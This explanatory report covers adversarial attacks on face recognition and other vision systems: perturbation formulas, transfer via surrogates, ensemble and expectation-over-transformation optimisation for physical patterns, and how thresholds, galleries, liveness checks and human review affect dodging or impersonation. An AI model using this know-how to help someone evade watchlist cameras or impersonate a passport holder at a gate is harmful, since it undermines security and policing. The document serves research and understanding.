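# Transfer of adversarial attacks from laboratory image classifiers to deployed vision systems

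## Adversarial images and the parts of a deployed system

An adversarial attack on a vision model is a deliberate change to an image, or to something in front of a camera, that makes the model give a wrong answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to a picture made a deep neural network misclassify it, and that the same change could also mislead a second network trained on different images. Most demonstrations since then have been similar, with one model on a laboratory computer receiving an altered image file and returning the wrong answer.

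A face recognition system at an airport combines such a model with a camera, software that prepares the image, a rule that turns scores into decisions, and often a person who checks the result. An attack that works on the file changes the system's result only if the alteration survives the camera and the preparation, moves a score far enough to change the decision, and gets past the remaining checks. How often an attack meets all these conditions is a separate question from whether the model makes an error.

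### How an image becomes adversarial

Let f be a model, x an image that it handles correctly, and δ (delta) a set of changes to the pixel values. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the limit the researcher sets on it. Under the "max norm", which many face studies use, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Without a limit the definition would be trivial, since anyone can change a model's answer by replacing a picture of a panda with one of a cat. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) explains that the phenomenon is interesting because x and x + δ can look identical to the human eye.

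To find δ, attackers borrow a tool from training. Developers train a model by reducing a cost, J, which is large when the answer is wrong. The gradient of J with respect to the image gives, for every pixel, the direction (brighter or darker) in which a small change raises the cost. Training uses gradients to adjust the model. The attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step:

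δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. Every pixel value moves by ε, up or down, whichever raises the cost. Each change does very little, but an image has many thousands of pixel values and the effects add up. Later methods repeat the step many times and trim δ back to the limit after each round.

In their best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's classification of an image by altering pixel values by ε, which they set to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A file preserves a change that small exactly, but printing the image and photographing it under the lighting of an arrivals hall will not.

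### Fixed labels and embeddings

GoogLeNet and traffic-sign classifiers choose their answers from a list of labels fixed at training. Face recognition can also work this way if the training set includes everyone the system will be used on. Tong, Chen and colleagues call this "closed-set" in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition against attacks. A border agency or a phone maker needs an "open-set" system, which can compare faces absent from its training data.

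Open-set systems do this with embeddings. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, a much-used recognition method, trained networks to classify photographs by identity (one of their training sets covered 85,000 people) and then discarded the classification layer. What remains turns a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels into a list of 512 numbers, the embedding. Training pushes embeddings of the same person to point in nearly the same direction, so that a system can compare two faces a and b by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

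cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same and falls as the angle between them grows. If the cosine exceeds a similarity threshold, τ (tau), the system classifies the two faces as the same person.

An attack succeeds only if it moves the score across τ. Changing the embedding is not enough, since almost any alteration to the image shifts some of the 512 numbers and makes f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). In dodging, the attacker prevents the system from recognising a person as himself, which requires cos(f(x + δ), f(r)) < τ, where r is the reference photograph of that person. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, call this "obfuscation"; other authors call it "evasion". In impersonation, the attacker makes the system recognise a person as a chosen other person, so the score against that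 other person's photograph has to rise above τ. If a man's new photograph scores 0.70 against his old one and τ is 0.30, a dodging pattern that lowers the score to 0.40 changes the embedding considerably, but the system still recognises him.

Embeddings are not necessarily the safer design. Tong and colleagues attacked five publicly available systems and found the open-set ones more vulnerable than the closed-set ones to several types of attack. However, their tests altered image files, including by adding simulated stickers and masks, and did not use a camera.

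A face recognition system can compare a face with one claimed identity, which is called verification, or search for it among many stored faces, called the gallery, which is identification. An identification system may raise an alert when a score passes the threshold, or it may return a candidate list of the highest-scoring gallery faces for a person to review.

### One face, from the camera to the officer

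Consider someone who walks up to a recognition system wearing an adversarial pattern. The camera comes first. A digital attack, which changes the pixels of an image file, skips this step: the attacker uploads the file, or posts it online where a face search company may collect it. A physical attack changes what the camera records, by means of printed glasses, a sticker or projected light, and the pattern has to reach the sensor at whatever distance, angle and brightness the place provides. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, point out that faint changes spread over a whole image are hard to print and photograph accurately, and that an attacker can alter his face but not the background behind it. Physical attacks therefore put a strong pattern in a small area:

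x_adv = (1 − M)·x + M·p,

where p is the pattern and M is a mask, equal to 1 where the artefact sits and 0 everywhere else. Inside the mask the small limit ε usually no longer applies. The pattern can be as bold as the attacker likes, at the price that people can see it.

Next, a detector finds the face and draws a box around it, and the system discards everything outside the box. The detector is itself a model, and different detectors draw different boxes. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of detector could cut an attack's success rate by up to 78%. A pattern may also stop the detector from finding any face. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, a re-evaluation of methods for protecting photographs from face search, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) count that as a success,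 because a system that finds no face cannot match it. This is right for their purpose, but at a gate that opens only on a match, it would keep the attacker out, so an extra component can help some attackers and hinder others.

Once it has the box, the software locates landmarks on the face, typically five. It rotates, scales and shifts the image to bring them to standard positions, then crops and resizes the result to fit the model. Developers do this to improve recognition. Kilany and Mahfouz cite an increase from 98.87% to 99.63% in the accuracy of FaceNet, an embedding model. Each pixel in the new crop is a blend of pixels from the old image, so a fine pattern computed for one pixel grid is weaker on another. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that an attacker who includes the alignment step when computing the pattern recovers most of the loss. All the steps between the captured image and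 the model, from detection to the final adjustment of pixel values, are called preprocessing.

The embedding model, which the attacker's calculation targeted, receives the image only at this stage. The model produces its 512 numbers, and the system computes the cosine and compares it with a threshold to decide whether there is a match. The operator chooses the threshold, and a stricter one makes impersonation harder and dodging easier.

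Many systems also check whether the camera is seeing an ordinary living face. A presentation attack shows the camera an artefact or an altered face to defeat a biometric system's policy. The software or hardware that tries to catch this is called presentation attack detection, or liveness or spoof detection, and it may run before the face comparison or alongside it. A pattern that moves an embedding in the right direction will not necessarily pass this check, and bold printed colours may make the attack easier to detect. An attacker can try to bypass the camera with an injection attack, which feeds false images into the system behind it. This avoids the problems of printing and lighting but requires breaking into the device or the connection.

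Human review, if there is any, comes last. A reviewer will probably not notice a faint digital change to an image, but an officer facing a traveller in garishly patterned glasses has a reason to ask about them.

### What the attacker knows

The gradient formula requires access to the model's parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system and black-box if they have little or none, with grey-box attacks in between. Deployed face recognition is mostly a black box to outsiders.

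One way around this is to send the target many slightly different images and learn from its responses. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is feasible against an online service that returns scores, but hardly feasible at a border, where the attacker has to walk up to the gate for each query. The alternative is a transfer attack, in which the attacker uses white-box methods to design the pattern on a surrogate, a model he can inspect, and then uses the result on the unseen target. This works when the two models have learned similar enough features, which is not guaranteed. The surrogate also has to approximate other parts of the system, such as the cropping, and an attacker who guesses the embedding model well but the cropping badly may still fail.

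### A phone, a border gate and a street camera

Which of these parts matter depends on where the system is used and what the attacker wants. Face ID, for example, unlocks Apple's phones by recognising the owner's face. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* describes a camera that projects thousands of invisible dots to build a depth map of the face and also captures an infrared image. The phone verifies the user by comparing these with the enrolled face. A thief has to impersonate the owner, because the phone stays locked if it does not recognise the face. A pattern computed on ordinary colour photographs is poorly suited to this, because a flat print does not reproduce the depth of the owner's face and ink may look quite different in infrared.

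According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, Face ID uses a separate neural network to guard against photos and masks. The matcher also works with hats and glasses, so wearing something on the face does not by itself cause a rejection. After five failed attempts the phone accepts only the passcode, so an attacker cannot learn by querying it repeatedly. No person reviews the attempts. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock the phone at less than 1 in 1,000,000, but that figure does not cover someone who has prepared an attack.

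Britain's ePassport gates also perform verification, matching the traveller's live face against the photograph in the passport chip, as a witness told a UK Parliament committee. The attacker here carries another person's passport and again needs impersonation. He also has to pass checks unrelated to his face. The government's guidance, *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, lists questions about the travel document, nationality and permission to enter among the reasons a traveller may have to see an officer.

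A deployed system also includes staff. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (2023) describes three roles: a roving officer oversees the queue, a monitoring officer supervises the gates on a screen and can sometimes intervene, and a referrals officer deals face to face with passengers the gates have not accepted. A passenger wearing a pattern that only prevents a match is therefore sent to the referrals officer. The supervision has gaps, though. The inspectors saw roving officers distracted by managing queues.

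London's Metropolitan Police uses street cameras for identification, comparing the faces of passers-by with those of people on a watchlist. Here a wanted man has the opposite goal, which is to dodge, or avoid being matched. He doesn't have to show a document or get a gate to open, but he does not control the angle or the light, and the camera may record him in many frames, any one of which could produce a match.

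Human review also works differently here, because officers respond to alerts and a successful dodge produces none, although an officer nearby may still notice a strange mask. Review can help when there is an alert. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that the system falsely flagged 10 people in the year to September 2025 and that officers did not stop four of them. *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a motion before the London Assembly, gave 12 false alerts for more than three million faces in 2025, or roughly one in 250,000. These figures count people whom the system matched wrongly. A dodging attack would instead raise the number of wanted people it missed, which cannot be determined from the false alerts or from the 962 arrests reported in the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

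### Kinds of evidence

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, but each study defines attempts and goals in its own way. System-level success is a stricter measure because it depends on what the whole system ends up doing, such as whether a phone unlocks, a gate opens or a wanted man gets past without being stopped. Few studies report it. Wang and colleagues collected 40 papers on physical attacks against face recognition from 2016 to 2024. They cite 26 for laboratory evaluations and only four for tests on complete products such as phones. In the laboratory evaluations, researchers photograph people wearing the artefact and pass the pictures to open models or commercial services.

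Theory and calculation can explain why an attack might carry over and how a threshold or a series of frames affects its chance of success, but they cannot establish how often attacks succeed in the real world. Digital experiments isolate the effect of a single processing step, with no camera involved. Laboratory trials with worn, printed or projected patterns add the camera, under conditions the researchers choose. Tests of commercial services cover models that outsiders cannot inspect, although the researchers usually supply the image. Traffic-sign tests on production cars are the closest comparison from outside face recognition, because the car's own camera and software process the altered sign. Spoof-detection tests and experiments on human reviewers each measure one barrier by itself. Incident reports show what people have done to working systems, but they usually lack a reliable count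 of failed attempts.

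## Theory: why an attack made for one model can fool another

A pattern computed from one face recognition model's gradients often affects a model that another company trained separately, even though the two models have different parameters and usually different training photographs and architectures (the arrangement of a network's layers). Researchers have looked for the reason in the training data, the gradients and the shape of the region where a model errs.

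### Features that both models learn

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute transfer to the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker makes the small changes allowed. Ordinary training uses useful features whether or not they are robust. If a faint texture is more common in pictures of cats, a classifier will use it alongside the ears, even though people cannot see it. Two models trained on similar pictures are likely to learn the same faint textures, so a pattern that alters them misleads both.

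"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) tested whether image classifiers learn from faint features that people don't notice. The researchers altered each training image slightly until a standard model assigned it to a wrong class chosen by a fixed rule (every dog becomes a cat, for example), then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. A new model trained on it still classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Guessing would score 10%, and normal training scored 95.3%. Since the visible features pointed to the wrong labels, the model must have learned from the faint ones. The researchers then trained five architectures on a similar set made with ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Attacks made for ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures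 that had learned most from this set.

That is a correlation across five architectures, and fragile features may not be the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples that do not exploit such features and do not transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, which occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so cannot keep them fully separate.

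Evidence on transfer between face models is mixed. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) found that the facial features that matter most to an embedding are specific to each model, which should limit transfer. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), which aims to disrupt face-swapping software, computed its changes on ArcFace and then compared each original photograph with its altered copy on three other face models (CosFace, SphereFace and ElasticFace). Cosine similarity fell by about 0.98 on average, a nearly total loss. However, the attack was digital and did not have to imitate anyone. The three models also use training methods closely related to ArcFace's, and a vendor's private model may be less similar.

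### Gradients that point the same way

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much of an attack's effect carries over. Let Jₛ be the surrogate's cost and Jₜ the target's. A small change δ raises the target's cost by about δ·∇Jₜ. If the attacker may move the image by a total length ε, he moves it along the surrogate's gradient, so δ = ε ∇Jₛ / ‖∇Jₛ‖. Substituting this gives

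ΔJₜ ≈ ε ‖∇Jₜ‖ R, where R = (∇Jₛ · ∇Jₜ) / (‖∇Jₛ‖ ‖∇Jₜ‖).

R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. When R is 1, the transfer attack does as well as a white-box attack. When R is 0.25, it raises the target's loss by a quarter as much, and the attacker needs a change about four times as large to match the white-box attack, provided the approximation still holds at that size. The factor ‖∇Jₜ‖ depends only on the target, so a model whose loss changes little when the image changes is harder to attack from any surrogate.

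According to Demontis and colleagues, transfer also depends on how much a surrogate's loss (its measure of error) varies when the model is retrained on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. If it varies a lot, the attacker is likely to exploit a quirk of one training run. Simpler models vary less and typically make better surrogates. In a possibly related result, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that, across 36 models, those hardened by adversarial training (training on attacked images with the correct labels) produced attacks that transferred better than attacks from standard models. A developer who publishes a robust model may therefore be giving attackers a better surrogate.

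The same algebra applies to face recognition if the loss function is the cosine similarity to a reference photograph. However, Demontis and colleagues tested attacks on trained models using handwritten digits and Android malware, not faces.

### Directions that both models share

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) searched for other directions that work in addition to the gradient, looking for mutually perpendicular changes to an image that each fool a model. With two simple networks that read handwritten digits, about 44 such directions per image fooled the source model, and 25 of those also fooled the target. With two convolutional networks, a design long standard in image recognition, the numbers were 15 and 2. Random combinations of the directions still fooled the second convolutional network 63% of the time.

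They also measured how far an image has to move before each model changes its classification. In the adversarial direction, the source network's boundary was 1.64 units away on average, and the boundary of a second, undefended network was only 0.32 units from the first. For an adversarially trained network, the gap was 0.63 units. The attack could move the image up to 5 units, enough to go well past the first boundary and cross the second. This is a reason for attackers to aim for a confident error on the source network instead of the smallest change that causes any error. Physical attacks use bold patterns, so they can make changes large enough to do this.

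Transfer can also fail completely. Tramèr and colleagues trained two models to tell 3s from 7s, a linear one that adds up weighted pixel values and a quadratic one that can also multiply pairs of pixels. Attacks transferred between them at a rate above 60%. They then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7, a difference that only the quadratic model could use. Both models remained easy to fool, but attacks made for one no longer worked on the other. A model can therefore be vulnerable to white-box attacks and still resist transfer attacks from a surrogate that has learned something different.

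### When the target is unknown

All three accounts predict partial transfer if the attacker does not know the target's architecture but the training data are similar. The amount of transfer depends on the pair of models. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) studied eight models for reading ballots and reported a transfer rate of 0.6% for one pair in physical tests.

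Unknown training data are a bigger problem. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragile features to the data, so attacks should still transfer between models trained on different samples of similar photographs, but less well as their training sets diverge. A public surrogate trained on celebrity photographs may share fewer features with a model trained on infrared images.

These explanations are least useful when the attacker doesn't know the target model's task, because a model trained for a different task may not rely on the features the attack disturbs. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) trained an attack on classifiers of everyday photographs and tested it on models for other image collections. One version left accuracy at about 22% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in a hundred classes, but at about 86% on SVHN, a collection of house-number images. The two tasks differ in difficulty,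 which probably explains part of the gap.

### Why impersonation transfers less well than dodging

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the two on large image classifiers. Untargeted examples transferred readily, but targeted examples made with methods existing at the time rarely produced the chosen label on another model. This may be because two models can have roughly the same boundary for a class such as "cat" but assign different labels to images outside it.

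Wang and colleagues classify dodging as untargeted and impersonation as targeted. In a 512-dimensional embedding space, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine near 0. At a threshold of 0.30, far fewer than one in a billion random directions would therefore match a given person. This is only a rough picture, because real faces do not spread evenly over all directions. Still, a dodging pattern will probably work if it pushes the target's embedding a long way in some unforeseen direction, whereas an impersonation pattern has to push it towards one small region that the attacker can locate only on his surrogate.

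The phone thief and the traveller with another person's passport therefore face a harder transfer problem than the wanted man on a London street.

### Making an attack less dependent on its surrogate

An attack can overfit, much as a student can memorise the answers to one exam paper: it exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that the target lacks. One remedy is to attack several surrogates at once, which means finding the permitted change that most increases their weighted average cost:

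maximise Σₖ wₖ Jₖ(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where k runs over the surrogates and the weights wₖ add up to 1. A change that fools all of them is more likely to rely on something the target shares. With ensembles of this general kind, Liu and colleagues did produce targeted examples that transferred at a high rate, and some of their images also fooled a commercial image service. A cheaper option is to take several versions of one model. Kilany and Mahfouz describe a method that saves copies at different stages of training, from different starting parameters, and report significantly better transfer between face models.

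Another remedy is to transform the image at random before computing each gradient, so the attacker maximises J(D(x + δ), y) with a new transformation D at every step. Changes that work only on one exact arrangement of pixels then tend to cancel out. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) combined this with several surrogates and momentum, and reached an average success rate of 73.0% against the top defences and official baselines from a 2017 competition. It tentatively explains transfer by suggesting that networks trained on the same dataset have similar decision boundaries. If so, such figures are a poor guide to success against a target with private training data.

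Momentum, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced into these attacks, keeps a running total g of past gradients:

g ← μg + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁, then x ← x + α · sign(g).

Here μ sets how much of the previous total to keep, α is the step size, and ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The running total smooths out sudden changes of direction and helps the search escape solutions that are good only compared with those nearby. The method won both the targeted and the untargeted attack contests in the 2017 competition. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports consistently higher success rates from an adaptive version.

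### The camera as another unknown

All of this concerns image files. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera would defeat such attacks. A car approaching a stop sign photographs it from many distances, and because the camera's resolution is fixed, a pattern's detail blurs or shrinks with distance. Even if the system misclassifies a few frames, the car can take a majority vote.

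Researchers attacked YOLO, a widely used object detector, by altering images of signs. One of their methods changed pixel values by up to 51 on a scale of 0 to 255. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them, and measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successful digital attacks that stopped working after printing and photographing. For an iterative attack, the rate was 32% at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres. When they fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it, the detector rarely erred, though in one case it reported a sports ball for two frames.

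The experiment supports less than the paper's title claims. YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered printed signs at the longer distance, and the researchers conceded that their attack on the detector spent effort on irrelevant outputs. Distance also did not always favour the defender. For one attack computed on a separate sign classifier, the destruction rate fell from 70% to 22% as the camera moved back, probably because its pattern was coarser. Most importantly, none of the attacks accounted for distance when computing the pattern, and Lu and colleagues left open whether one that did could work under most viewing conditions.

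Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with a method they called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution T of things that may happen to the image on its way to the model, such as rotation, rescaling, dimmer light and camera noise, and optimises the average result:

maximise E_{t∼T}[log P(y* | t(x′))], subject to E_{t∼T}[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε,

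where x′ is the altered image or surface, y* the wrong label the attacker wants, P the probability the model gives it, and d the visible difference. In practice a computer draws a batch of random transformations at each step and averages the gradients. The method resembles input diversity, but here the transformations stand for real conditions.

The best-known object from "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" is a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in two. The attack on a baseball, meant to make the classifier label it an espresso, succeeded in 59 of 100. These targeted attacks on physical objects disproved the general claim that changes of viewpoint defeat adversarial patterns.

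Athalye and colleagues tested their objects on the same model they had used to design them, so the attack was white-box and did not test transfer. They also state that the method gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution of viewing conditions, so an object designed for office lighting may fail in a sunlit arrivals hall. For the turtle, that distribution included every rotation but only camera distances from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a ratio of 1.2, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance. Widening the distribution generally requires a more visible pattern, and if it is too wide, no pattern will work.

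In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported that signs another group had made to fool a classifier given neatly cropped pictures did not fool two standard detectors. Two months later, the same sceptics published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), which presented patterns that fooled both detectors, including on physical objects, although the changes had to be large.

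### No success rate for a particular system

An attacker who wants to dodge an unseen face recognition system through a camera can combine the two kinds of averaging:

minimise Σₖ wₖ E_{t∼T}[cos(fₖ(t(x_adv)), fₖ(r))],

where x_adv is the face with the artefact on it, r the reference photograph and fₖ the k-th surrogate. For impersonation, r is a photograph of the other person and the attacker maximises the sum. The surrogates represent his guess about the model, and T his guess about the camera, the lighting and the preprocessing. The optimisation can show how well a pattern does under those guesses, but it cannot establish whether they fit the system at the gate.

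He mostly cannot obtain the quantities needed to predict whether the attack will work. Computing R requires the target's gradient, and predicting success from a known drop in the score also requires the threshold and the starting score. Success depends on the person too. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) found that some face images consistently fail in transfer attacks, both with its own method and with a classical iterative one, so an average hides large differences between individuals. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers' report on the 2017 contest, the share of examples that transfer can be anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors. A vendor could compute R between its own model and public surrogates, but outsiders have to present the pattern to the system and count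 how often it works.

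## Calculations: thresholds, candidate lists and repeated frames

A vision system can turn similarity scores into decisions using a single threshold, a ranked list of candidates or a search repeated over many video frames. Simple arithmetic shows how much this choice matters to an attacker. The numbers in examples that begin with "suppose" are illustrative.

### The same attack at two thresholds

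Suppose a man's new photograph scores 0.70 against his old one, and a dodging pattern designed on a surrogate lowers the score to 0.38. A stranger scores 0.05 against a passport holder's photograph, and an impersonation pattern raises the score to 0.33. At a threshold of 0.30, dodging fails and impersonation succeeds. At a threshold of 0.45, the same dodging pattern succeeds and the same impersonation pattern fails.

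Both attacks fail when the threshold τ is between 0.33 and 0.38. In general, let d be the score that remains after dodging and m the score the impersonator reaches. The operator can stop both attacks only if m is lower than d, by setting τ between them. If better attacks push d below m, every threshold lets at least one attack through.

Operators don't know d or m, so they set τ based on the errors the system makes on ordinary faces. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that score above τ. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below τ. Raising τ reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. An operator typically decides how many false matches are tolerable and sets τ accordingly.

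Research papers and border agencies can use very different false match rates. ROC (2025), a US vendor, reports its results on NIST's border datasets at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000. Croft and colleagues, in their study of preprocessing, evaluated attacks at a rate of 5%, so one stranger in twenty would match. A border system with the same model would need a higher threshold, and more of their dodging attacks would then succeed. An impersonation success rate measured at a 5% false match rate would overstate the danger at a border.

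A similarity score also means little without its threshold. Croft and colleagues set the threshold, τ, separately for each face detector when they tested LowKey, a tool that alters photographs so that face searches fail. With one detector, a person's altered photographs had an average similarity of 0.33 to a clean one, and 96% of the attacks succeeded. With another detector, only 66% succeeded even though the average similarity was lower, at 0.18, probably because the second system's threshold was also much lower.

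Commercial services often let the customer choose the threshold. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, the documentation for Amazon's face comparison service, describes a similarity score from 0 to 100. It suggests, as examples, a threshold of 95 for identity checks, where some users may try to fool the system, and 80 for finding people in films or photo albums. iBeta, a testing laboratory, tested the service at a threshold of 95 on sharp, well-lit and unobstructed photographs. The service rejected about 1 in 3,550 genuine pairs and accepted about 1 in 830,000 false ones, with each rate taken from the worst of six demographic groups for that type of error. AWS advises customers to collect their own labelled pairs and try different thresholds until they are satisfied. Unless those pairs include attacks, customers can't estimate d or m from the results.

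Whether the man avoids a match also depends on his score without the pattern. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), NIST's evaluation of search algorithms, lists ageing and poor image quality among the main reasons genuine scores fall. Suppose the man's old photograph is twelve years old and he scores 0.55 against it instead of 0.70. If the pattern still removes 0.32, he ends at 0.23, below even the threshold of 0.30.

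### Why large galleries need stricter thresholds

A search compares one face with N faces in a gallery, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the share of searches for unenrolled people that return at least one false match is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ ≈ N · FMR when the result is small.

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that wrongly return a match. With a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, the FPIR is about 1% for a gallery of 10,000 and about 63% for a gallery of a million.

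A test of Amazon's service by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) shows the effect. The ACLU searched for all 535 members of Congress in a gallery of 25,000 arrest photographs. *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018) reports incorrect matches for 28 members, or about 5%. By the formula above, that corresponds to only one false match in about 470,000 comparisons. Wood, an Amazon manager, objected that the default threshold of 80 was wrong for police work and recommended 99. Amazon also reran the test on a larger dataset and reported no misidentifications, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). The dispute was about false matches of innocent people. Raising the threshold to 99 reduces these, but it also makes dodging easier for anyone who really is in the gallery.

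National-scale galleries require very strict thresholds. Grother and colleagues calculate that in a gallery of 12 million, limiting false positives to 1 in 400 searches means a false match rate of about 1 in 5 billion per comparison. They add that the formula does not fit every algorithm, since some adjust their scores to keep false positives steady as the gallery grows.

Staffing can also determine the threshold. In an example from Grother and colleagues, a passport office receives 10,000 applications a day and has enough reviewers to check 10 cases an hour. Working around the clock, they can check 240 cases a day, so the office sets its threshold to produce false alarms in 2.4% of searches. With more reviewers, the office could lower the threshold, which would make dodging harder without any change to the software.

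Strict thresholds make systems miss people even when nobody attacks. In the 2021 results, with 12 million people enrolled and one false alarm allowed per thousand searches, the two most accurate algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people they should have found. Those error rates are now out of date. Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* reports one vendor's claim that it has cut its errors in border searches by more than 40% since 2025. But stricter thresholds still cause more misses, and if a person's ordinary score is just above the threshold, a weak adversarial pattern is enough to push it below.

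A large gallery therefore tends to help someone who wants to dodge recognition and to hinder someone who must impersonate one particular person. But if a gym compares each visitor with all its members, an intruder needs to match only one of them, no matter which, so every additional member gives him another chance.

### Falling off a candidate list

Police searches often work without a strict threshold. *About-Face*, from the US watchdog POGO, describes systems that return a single identity, a ranked list without weak candidates, or a full list however weak the candidates are. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used a full list with Amazon's software, and told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. Amazon's current documentation lists a moratorium on police use of its face matching in criminal investigations, but other suppliers also offer ranked lists.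 Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* describes two NIST experiments, one with a threshold that limits false positives to 0.3% of searches and one in which the algorithm returns a fixed number of candidates.

Grother and colleagues count a search as a miss if the right person is outside the top k candidates or scores below τ. With a threshold, a dodger can escape by either route. When τ is zero, a lower score helps him only if enough strangers overtake him. His expected rank is roughly

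rank ≈ 1 + (N − 1) · FMR(s),

where s is the score he has left and FMR(s) is the share of strangers who score higher than that.

Suppose the dodging pattern leaves the dodger with a score of 0.38, and one stranger in 100,000 scores higher. In a gallery of 10,000, he is probably still first. In a gallery of a million, about ten strangers score higher, so he loses first place but stays on a list of 50. In a gallery of 12 million, about 120 strangers score higher, and he drops off the list. With a million people enrolled, he loses first place if roughly one stranger in a million beats his score, but he leaves the top 50 only if about one in 20,000 does. If the gallery has 50 faces or fewer, he can't leave the list at all, which is one reason researchers dispute tests of photo-cloaking tools on small galleries.

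The formula assumes that strangers score about the same against an altered face as against an ordinary one. An adversarial pattern might instead push the face's embedding towards a crowded part of the gallery, where more strangers would score above the true match.

An attack can push the right person out of first place without removing them from the candidate list, as a test on Amazon's service shows. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) compared the LowKey tool with an earlier one, Fawkes, by altering the gallery photographs of 100 people and then searching with unaltered ones. Without protection, the right person came first in 93.7% of searches and was among the top 50 in 95.4%. Fawkes reduced the first-place rate to 77.5% but the top-50 rate only to 94.9%, so nearly everyone it displaced from first place was still on the list. LowKey reduced the two rates to 0.6% and 2.4%.

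NIST (2019) found that, even without an attack, for at least 5% of images systems often ranked the right person first but with scores too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. A high threshold would discard these matches, while a reviewer would see them in a ranked list. A dodging pattern that produced the same weak score would therefore prevent an automatic alert but would fail if a detective reviewed the list.

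The relevant k is the number of faces the reviewer actually examines. Suppose the right person comes first in 95% of searches and is missing from the list of 50 in the rest. A reviewer who stops on finding him looks at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45 faces on average. If a pattern pushes a man down to rank 30, the reviewer has to reject 29 strangers before reaching him. A reviewer who stops after ten never sees him, however good that reviewer is at comparing faces. Agencies have reasons to keep lists short, and ID Tech Wire reported that NIST's algorithm report cards now show how even low thresholds can shorten them. Such a threshold saves work, but it again lets a dodger escape by scoring below it.

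### Ten frames or five attempts

A man walking past a street camera has to stay below the threshold in every frame that the system searches. Suppose he dodges each frame with probability 0.9 and the frames are independent. The probability of dodging all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If an attack succeeds on 90% of single photographs in the laboratory, and succeeds independently on each camera frame at the same rate, the probability that it succeeds in all of thirty frames is 0.9^30, or about 0.04. An attack that must work in every frame as a person walks past the camera would therefore fail about 96% of the time.

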